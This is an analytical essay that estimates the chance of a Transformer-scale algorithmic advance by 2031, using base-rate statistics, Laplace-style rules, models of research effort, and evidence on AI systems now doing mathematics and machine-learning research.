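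## What is the base rate of a major algorithmic advance?

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an advance comparable to the Transformer in the next five years by counting past advances of that size in machine learning and calculating how often they occurred. Counting is the harder step, because people disagree about which advances qualify.

### Three tests and a list

Consider three tests for a major advance, from the loosest to the strictest:

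- Adoption: most developers in at least one large area of machine learning, such as image generation, took up the method.
- Redirection: leading developers moved much of their staff and computing power to a kind of system they had not been building before.
- Replacement: a new network design took over from the leading design in at least two areas.

The table applies them to ten well-known advances since AlexNet.

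| Year | Advance | Adoption | Redirection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2014 | Attention, added to recurrent networks | Yes | No | No |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes | Yes | No | No |
| 2015 | Residual connections, which let signals skip layers | Yes | No | No |
| 2017 | Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
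| 2018 | Training on general text first, then on a specific task | Yes | Arguably | No |
| 2020 | Diffusion models for images | Yes | No | No |
| 2022 | Chinchilla rule | Yes | No | No |
| 2022 | Training chatbots on human ratings of their answers | Yes | No | No |
| 2024 | Reasoning training | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Total | 10 | 3 or 4 | 1 |

Several entries are judgement calls. AlexNet fails the replacement test because convolutional networks dated from the 1980s. The Transformer passes because it took over language and, from about 2020, much of image recognition. Reasoning training passes the redirection test because competitors followed OpenAI so quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model in January 2025, probably at a fraction of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Lu and colleagues also count three breakthroughs,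 but their third is large language models, which grew out of the 2018 work, and accepting both their third and the one listed here would bring the total to four.

The results of a numerical test would depend on the estimate and scale used, although such a test would look more objective. If we required a compute-equivalent gain of at least ten, the Transformer would pass by the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues (352 at the scale of 2023) but fail by that of Ho and colleagues (7.2). Reasoning training, at roughly ten, would be at the threshold. The Chinchilla rule would fail at the scale of 2023 but pass at 10²⁴ operations. AlexNet has no comparable estimate.

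Some forecasters count much smaller steps. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a forecast based on counting insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. Such a list can have dozens of entries, so another insight within five years is almost certain. The forecast then depends on how many more insights a given goal requires, which nobody knows.

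### From a count to a chance

If advances arrive as a Poisson process, and a field had S of them in the last T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − e^(−S × t/T)

The list starts with AlexNet in 2012, so it covers 14 years. Three advances in 14 years is an average of 1.07 every five years (3 × 5/14). At that rate, the chance of at least one in a five-year period is 1 − e^(−1.07), or 66 percent.

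| Test | Advances in 14 years | Expected in next five | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 10 | 3.6 | 97% |
| Redirection, including 2018 | 4 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Redirection | 3 | 1.1 | 66% |
| Replacement | 1 | 0.4 | 30% |

Two forecasters could agree about every event in the field's history and still put the odds of a major advance at 30 and 97 percent, because they would be answering different questions.

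The estimate also depends on the starting date. If we start in 1986, backpropagation, the LSTM, AlexNet and the Transformer make four advances in forty years. At one per decade, the chance of another within five years is 39 percent, or 46 percent if reasoning training counts as a fifth. The longer record covers more events, but for most of those forty years machine learning had a small fraction of today's researchers.

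### When the rate is uncertain

These figures assume the rate is known, but three events give very little information about it. We can't rule out a rate of one per decade, which would produce three or more advances in 14 years 17 percent of the time, or a rate of one every two years, which would produce three or fewer 8 percent of the time.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, in which the probability of a rate r is proportional to

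r^(a−1) × e^(−br)

The gamma is convenient because updating it takes only addition. After S events in T years, a becomes a + S and b becomes b + T, so the starting belief works like an imaginary record of a events in b years. If we then average e^(−rt), the chance of no event at a known rate, over all the possible rates, the chance of no event in the next t years is

((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + S)

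Suppose a forecaster's starting belief counts as much as having observed one advance in ten years, and the forecaster then sees three more in 14 years. The chance of none in the next five years is (24/29)⁴, or 47 percent, so the chance of at least one is 53 percent. A forecaster with a different starting belief would get a different answer, so we need to decide what to assume when we know almost nothing.

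The traditional way to estimate this rate is Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) pointed out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule breaks down when events happen over time and it is unclear what counts as a trial. Their example is a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a trial is a decade, the region has had one failure, and the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If a trial is a year, it has had ten failures, and the chance is 11/21, or 52 percent. The answers differ because, before any data come in, the rule gives a quiet decade a 1/2 chance if trials are decades but a 1/11 chance if they are years.

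Their solution is to choose a starting belief that stays the same whether we measure time in days or in centuries. Only one kind does, in which the probability of a rate r is proportional to 1/r. It makes a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. In the gamma formula, this corresponds to a = 0 and b = 0, so the chance of no event in the next t years becomes

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

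If the period starts at the first event, that event was bound to be in the record, so it carries no information and we should leave it out. If there have been no events, the formula gives a zero chance of one at any future time, so Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event, and they do this in every case for consistency. These two adjustments cancel when the period starts at an event, so the exponent is −S. When someone fixed the period in advance, only the imaginary event applies, and the exponent is −(S + 1).

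| Test | Known rate | Clock starts at an advance | Period fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Redirection | 66% | 60% | 71% |
| Replacement | 30% | 34% | 46% |

For redirection, 60 percent is the fairer figure, since we chose 2012 as the starting year because AlexNet was a breakthrough. Both calculations give an expected 1.07 advances, but this figure is lower than 66 percent because it accounts for uncertainty in the rate. A very low rate would raise the chance of no advance by more than a very high rate would reduce it. The 90 percent range for the rate runs from one advance every 17 years to one every 2.2 years, which gives a five-year chance of between 25 and 89 percent.

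In the replacement row, the 34 percent estimate counts time from the Transformer, nine and a half years ago. The 46 percent estimate uses the whole 14 years and counts two events, only one of which is real. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have watched for only a short time.

### Does more research bring more advances?

Every figure so far assumes that the number of advances depends only on how much time passes. But far more people now work on machine learning, and the forecast depends on what their extra effort achieves. Suppose that cumulative research effort on machine learning has doubled every three years and produced the three redirecting advances in 14 years.

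Advances may grow with the logarithm of total effort, as the number of records does when researchers draw from a fixed pool. Total effort doubled 4.67 times in 14 years, growing by a factor of 25.4. The natural logarithm of 25.4 is 3.23, so the three advances in that period work out to 3/3.23, or 0.93, per unit of the logarithm. Five more years of the same growth would multiply total effort by 3.17, which has a logarithm of 1.16. The expected number of advances is then 0.93 × 1.16, or about 1.1. This matches the steady-rate figure because the logarithm rises by the same amount every year under steady exponential growth.

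The other possibility is that advances are proportional to effort, so that a thousand researcher-years bring as many today as they did in 2012. If the total effort up to 2012 is one unit, the total by 2026 is 25.4 units. The 24.4 units added since 2012 brought three advances, or 0.123 per unit. By 2031 the total would be 80.6 units, and at that rate the 55.2 units added after 2026 would bring 6.8 advances.

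If yearly effort stops growing in 2026, five years at that pace would add 1.16 times the present total, because a total that doubles every three years is growing at 23.1 percent of its size per year. The total would then be 2.16 times as large. The natural logarithm of 2.16 is 0.77, which gives 0.7 advances in the logarithmic model. In the proportional model, the added effort is 29.3 units, which gives 3.6 advances.

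| Expected advances, 2026–2031 | Logarithm of effort | Proportional to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps doubling every three years | 1.1 (66% chance of at least one) | 6.8 (99.9%) |
| Yearly effort stops growing | 0.7 (51%) | 3.6 (97%) |

All four cells use the same history. Whether the list includes the 2018 work changes the forecast from 1.1 to 1.4 advances, whereas the choice of model changes it from 1.1 to 6.8. Other models give forecasts in between. For example, if the number of advances grows with the square root of total effort, the forecast for five more years of growth is about 2.9.

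As long as growth continues, the assumed doubling time cancels out of the logarithmic model, but in the proportional model, shortening it from three years to two would raise the forecast from 6.8 to 14. Three years may be too long. Accepted papers at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied have recently doubled about every two and a half years, although papers are only a rough guide to effort. One of the conferences, ICLR, grew about nineteenfold from its 198 papers in 2017, doubling every 1.9 years, though it started small.

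The list gives some evidence for the logarithmic model over the proportional one. With effort doubling every three years, the seven years since late 2019 had about five times as much new effort as the seven before. The list has five advances in the earlier half, not counting AlexNet, and four in the later half, where the proportional model predicts about 25. Even a careless compiler would be unlikely to miss twenty recent advances as large as residual connections. But people who write such lists may name a similar number of highlights for every period regardless of how much happened, so this evidence is not conclusive.

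### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Machine learning has too short a history to give a good base rate, so some researchers have looked at technology in general. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. At that rate it would take 100 years to reach 800, so if someone reaches 800 in five years, the jump is 95 years.

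AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least a century ahead of the earlier trend, and robust if it clearly broke from that trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both. One was the atomic bomb, which put energy per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to have them, so a third is an upper limit. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about half a percent over five years.

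The best-known breakthroughs in AI don't qualify as jumps, so that half a percent is not the chance of another Transformer. AlexNet, for example, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the image contest, although that trend covered only two years.

A breakthrough does not always produce the largest jump. The first copper oxide superconductor, in 1986, equaled only 26 years of progress, while the yttrium compound of 1987 equaled 140. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the speed of progress. Of the fifteen trends with at least one sharp change of speed, fourteen had such a change coincide with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a breakthrough may be easier to see in the slope of a trend than in any single step.

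A technology can improve for years without affecting a record. Until 1919, ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to fly the 1,600 miles non-stop. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, roughly quadrupled the record speed. Grace found a similar pattern with intercontinental missiles, and argued that someone who had watched rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. A network design that is only useful at a very large scale might follow the same pattern.

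*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. The author judged each one mostly by reading its entry. Twelve, or 24 percent, seemed to have had a big jump. The author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four, or 8 percent.

Leaving out printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to jump, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That implies a chance of about 1 percent a year, but only for technologies that jump at some point. If about a tenth of technologies do, the chance for a random technology is 0.1 percent a year, the same as the earlier estimate. For AI, the author raised the estimate to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if so, a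 2 percent chance each year. Together, these give about a 3 percent chance over five years. The author admits that this adjustment wasn't principled.

### Records that shrink

Records on machine-learning benchmarks are a closer reference class. Erdil and Sevilla studied 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured each improvement on a scale where cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 percent counts about as much as cutting it from 10 to 5. The size of the nth improvement shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−0.57), so a typical tenth improvement was about 27 percent as large as the first. Improvements in speedrunning records shrank faster, with an exponent of about −0.93, so the tenth was about 12 percent as large as the first. Erdil and Sevilla took the slower decline in machine learning as a sign that the benchmarks were far from their limits.

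Individual improvements varied widely around the trend. According to the fitted model, about one in fifty is ten times as large as the recent ones. A benchmark that gets two new records a year would then have an 18 percent chance of at least one improvement that large in five years.

But this isn't the base rate of a major advance either. If one improvement in fifty is a leap, the data contain about thirty leaps, and most of them can't have opened a new line of work, because a team can make a leap on one benchmark by being the first to try a large model on it. A breakthrough may also raise scores on hundreds of benchmarks without an unusual leap on any of them. The records are also short, with no more than 13 improvements on any benchmark, and they stop a year before ChatGPT.

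The timing of records helps distinguish the two models of effort. With a fixed pool and constant effort, the wait for each new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the last. For example, a record in the top 10 percent of attempts takes about ten tries to beat. The new record will be in about the top 5 percent, so beating it takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla found instead that the gaps between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly.

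Exponentially growing effort would explain the constant gaps, but this didn't persuade the two researchers, because almost any series of records can be fitted with the right assumptions about how effort grew and how results are distributed. The benchmark data are therefore compatible with the logarithmic model but do little to confirm it.

### Late recognition and hindsight

Any list of major advances probably includes too few from the most recent years, because people take time to recognise an advance. A list drawn up in 2000 might well have left out the LSTM. The mathematical idea behind diffusion models dates from 2015, five years before anyone used it to generate images that could compete with the best.

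To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that recognition takes five years on average and that an overlooked advance has the same chance of recognition every year. People would then have recognised about two thirds of the advances since 2012. If they have recognised three, there would be about 4.5 in total, including 1.5 whose importance nobody has noticed yet. That raises the five-year chance of an advance from 66 to 80 percent. Roughly 60 percent of the advances that people recognise in the next five years would already be in print.

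Five years is probably too long for methods that win a contest as soon as they appear. AlexNet and reasoning training both caught on within a year or so. Five years may be too short for a design whose advantage appears only in very expensive training runs.

Hindsight can distort the list in the other direction. GANs were the leading way to generate images for several years, and a list written in 2018 would have placed them near the top. Diffusion models have since displaced them, and many people compiling a list today would leave GANs out. If lists drop methods that faded, a forecast based on them predicts only the advances that will last, which will be fewer than those people announce over the next five years.

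Hindsight can also make real breakthroughs look gradual. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that anyone who digs through enough archives can make a development look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The author replied that the study hadn't involved such digging, and that any such bias would make 24 percent a lower limit.

### Overlapping advances

The ten advances on the list aren't independent, which weakens the Poisson calculations. The Chinchilla rule, training on human ratings and reasoning training all improve language models based on the Transformer, which extended the attention mechanism of 2014. Without the Transformer, those three advances would probably be missing from the list, or would have come later and in another form.

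A single entry in a list of advances can cover two ideas. Highway Networks, published in May 2015, let signals skip layers through learned gates. Seven months later, residual networks removed the gates and added the signal back in directly, which made very deep networks much easier to train. The count therefore depends on whether the list includes both ideas or only the one that was widely adopted. Similarly, in 2016 a team matched recurrent networks on one language task using attention without any recurrence, a year before the Transformer did so for translation.

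One remedy is to group related advances into families. AlexNet and residual connections form one family, deep networks for images. Attention, the Transformer and the four later advances in language models form a second. GANs and diffusion models both generate images but work on different principles, so they could be one family or two. That makes three or four families in 14 years. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 60 percent chance of a new family within five years if there have been three, and 71 percent if there have been four.

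The attention family has had six advances in about twelve years. The same rule gives an 88 percent chance of another within five years, compared with 34 percent for a new design that replaces the leading one in at least two areas.

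## Can the next advance be forecast now that AI does research?

In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether something would replace the Transformer. Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, and Rush bet against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market where people trade on the outcome with play money, uses the bet's wording.

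Frankle will almost certainly win. Less than four weeks remain, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the leading language models are still Transformers. In May 2024, two users of the forecasting site Metaculus posted almost the same question. An early group of 13 forecasters gave Transformers a 72 percent chance of keeping their lead, and about a year before the deadline, 19 forecasters gave them 98 percent. Traders on Manifold were more cautious, putting the chance at 56 percent at one point and 64 percent later.

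When the two men made the bet, the Transformer was about five years old and had to last another four and a half for Frankle to win. Sevilla and Erdil's rule would have given him a 53 percent chance. We can't tell from one win whether that was too low. The win also shouldn't change the 34 percent chance of a replacement in the next five years, because that figure already accounts for the nine and a half years the Transformer has lasted.

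### What counts as a Transformer?

The bet doesn't specify how much a design can change before it stops being "Transformer-like". A separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has an explicit test. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A model qualifies if attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. Linear attention, a version that uses less computation by keeping a running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens, also counts.

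Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2024, shows how hard this test is to apply. Only one in eight of its layers uses standard attention. The others are Mamba layers, which carry a memory forward through the text, somewhat as an LSTM does. Jamba fails the test if we count only the standard attention layers. But we can rewrite Mamba-style layers mathematically as a form of linear attention, in which case every layer counts and Jamba passes.

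A successor may well be a mixture like this, with each generation using less attention. If half of the possible successors still counted as Transformer-like, the chance of a replacement would fall from 34 percent to about 21 percent, even though the technology would change just as much.

The bet also covers only the design of the network. Reasoning training arrived while the bet was running and redirected the whole industry without displacing the Transformer. One Manifold trader sold his stake against the Transformer because he expected researchers to mostly give up looking for new designs and work on better reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models.

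### How good have AI forecasts been?

Most AI forecasts concern how well models will perform, and most recent ones have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

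| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

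Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something between the two trends. He also misjudged low scores. Near the bottom of an S-curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a benchmark with very low scores may be only a few steps from being solved.

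An earlier set of forecasts, for the end of 2025, did better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7. The median forecasts were fairly close on software engineering and computer use, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Todd's misses are also far from independent, since one acceleration explains most of them. They justify a moderate upward correction, but they don't show that AI forecasts are always too low.

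More importantly, none of these forecasts was about a new method. In March 2025 Todd predicted that four existing sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on general text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. So far they have. His record is evidence that progress from existing methods can continue faster than people expect, but it is weak evidence about when a new method will succeed them.

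In a 2025 survey of 475 people, most of them academics, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But researchers have underestimated what current methods can do. Todd notes that in December 2024, over 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but it happened in 2026.

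### Is a successor coming?

Several well-known researchers think the field needs a new approach. Llion Jones, who helped invent the Transformer, is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that announced a group in September to look for alternatives. Sakana AI (2026) argues that current systems confidently make things up, do badly in truly new situations and use a great deal of energy, whereas brains learn continuously and from far less data. The company would therefore find it surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. One of the group's projects trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation.

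Yann LeCun thinks a system that predicts the next token can't understand the physical world or plan well, and he favours networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next. In January 2025 he predicted that the current kind of language model would last another three to five years. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, describes the years up to 2020 as an age of research and the years since as an age of scaling. In late 2025 he argued that the field was returning to research, because a hundred times more scale would no longer transform everything. He guessed that systems able to learn as well as people were 5 to 20 years away.

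These three all work for companies that depend on finding something new, so they have an interest in the answer. Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, has more to lose, and *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him betting on a new architecture that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". He gave no date, so a forecaster can agree that another such design exists and still think it unlikely to appear by 2031. LeCun's prediction is more useful because it expires in January 2030 and so can be proved wrong.

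Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no exact method can avoid this growth if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. Their proof doesn't show that a design needing less computation would work as well. By mid-2023 researchers had proposed dozens of such designs, but none had replaced standard attention in more than a few niches.

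The case for improving the present method is mostly that it gets results, since all four of Todd's sources of progress still work. Sakana AI concedes that developers can keep advancing by adjusting the popular components, and that a first jump to something new may look worse, which is the trap in the earlier example of two designs and two training methods.

The two sides partly answer different questions. LeCun and Sutskever are asking whether current methods can lead to human-level learning, while a company deciding what to train next year only has to ask whether those methods will beat its last model. As long as they will, few companies will risk a huge training run on an untested design. Strong results from current methods therefore lower the chance of a replacement by 2031, and a stall would raise it. For now, this is a reason to estimate that chance at somewhat below 34 percent, unless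 AI itself makes the search for a replacement much cheaper.

### The surge in mathematics

AI has already sped up discovery in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. The rate rose from less than one a year to 64 a year, an increase of at least 70-fold that a Poisson process with a constant rate could not plausibly produce. The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

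The largest single batch came from OpenAI in October. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results. About 63 percent were full solutions, and another 27 percent solved special cases. Each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

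Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, so the models did not succeed mainly by searching through millions of cases for one. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most prominent problems, slightly lower than the share among human solutions over the past decade.

Many of the ideas in these solutions already existed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart. This looks like Weitzman's recombination, in that known ideas had not been tried everywhere because nobody had had the time.

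So the slow pace before 2026 didn't mean that mathematicians had run out of problems they could solve with known ideas. As with chirped pulse amplification, a tool from outside the field ended a slow period. For machine learning, this is a good reason to distrust a base rate from years when people did all the research. It should raise the estimated chance of a major advance, and also widen the range around that estimate because the record contains no earlier case of a tool that does research.

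The surge on this list can't last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems remain. That is enough for about a year at the current pace, and they are probably harder than the solved ones. A decline should follow, as in Kortum's fixed pool.

Solving a famous problem also doesn't guarantee a useful method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n × log n steps for n numbers, and the new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, that would save less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them. But an advance in machine learning counts as a breakthrough only if developers adopt it, which is a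 harder test.

Mathematics also shows how quickly a judgement of AI goes out of date. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought the models could solve problems of about contest level. He told Epoch AI that they had not really solved problems that required creativity and couldn't do tasks that take a person six months, an assessment that was obsolete by May.

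### Can AI do open-ended research?

A computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

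Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research projects and analysing data. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

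In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the limit on answer length set too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong, Burnham and Bye also found that AI could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

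Reusing existing ideas can still produce advances. The Transformer combined known parts, and so did many of the new proofs. The harder task is deciding which of thousands of possible combinations deserves an expensive test, and noticing when the test went wrong. A proof checker does both for a mathematician, but in machine learning people still do much of this work.

Another question is whether AI agents explore as widely as human researchers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (May 2026), Tang and Yang analyzed 219,655 research ideas that AI agents had generated in 155 areas of science. The agents started from sets of five published papers, could search for more, and were told to be original. Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between ideas, which is close to 0 when two ideas mean nearly the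 same thing.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were narrower than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. Mathematics was the exception, which fits its surge. Using a larger model didn't obviously help, since GPT-5.4's ideas were closer together on average than those of the four much smaller models in the study.

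The second row probably exaggerates the gap. The human papers in that comparison each cited at least one of the five starting papers, but people often cite a paper for a tool or in a passing remark when their own work is on a different subject, and such work is bound to be further from the starting papers. All the models in the study are older than today's best. The finding on breadth is more convincing, though a difference of 7.5 percent is modest.

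If agents mostly elaborate on nearby work, they will speed up the development of existing methods more than the search for a replacement. Another widely adopted method was already almost certain within five years, so a forecaster should then expect such methods to appear more often but leave the chance of a replacement about where it was. That chance could even fall if companies let agents set more of their research agenda, since this would add to the concentration on existing methods that worries Lu and colleagues.

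### Waiting for experiments

Even a perfect AI researcher would need to run experiments, which in machine learning use a great deal of compute. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the compute used to find it, but a network design may show its full advantage only in large training runs, as the Transformer did and Canon layers may have done. An agent can propose a thousand designs in an afternoon, but no company can afford to train a thousand large models to compare them.

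Suppose AI makes all the thinking and programming in a research project ten times as fast, but doesn't shorten the experiments. If experiments took a share w of the project's time before, the whole project now goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/10)

When w is a half, the factor is only 1.8, and even infinitely fast thinking would at most double the speed of research. The table shows how the speed-up would change the chance of at least one advance that redirects the field in the next five years. It cautiously assumes that advances grow with the logarithm of total research effort. It also assumes that the speed-up begins now and lasts.

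| Share of time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up | Chance of a redirecting advance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 66% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 77% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0% | 10 | 95% |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how far extra thinking can make up for limited compute. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that companies could largely substitute researchers for compute. The other, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models, implied that companies could not. Four companies were too few to determine which version was right.

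Researchers might get around the limit by making experiments more informative. If AI could reliably predict from small runs which designs would perform best at large scale, the same compute would test many more ideas. This is plausible, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was visible in its scaling exponent even in fairly small models. But researchers would still need a large run to check the prediction.
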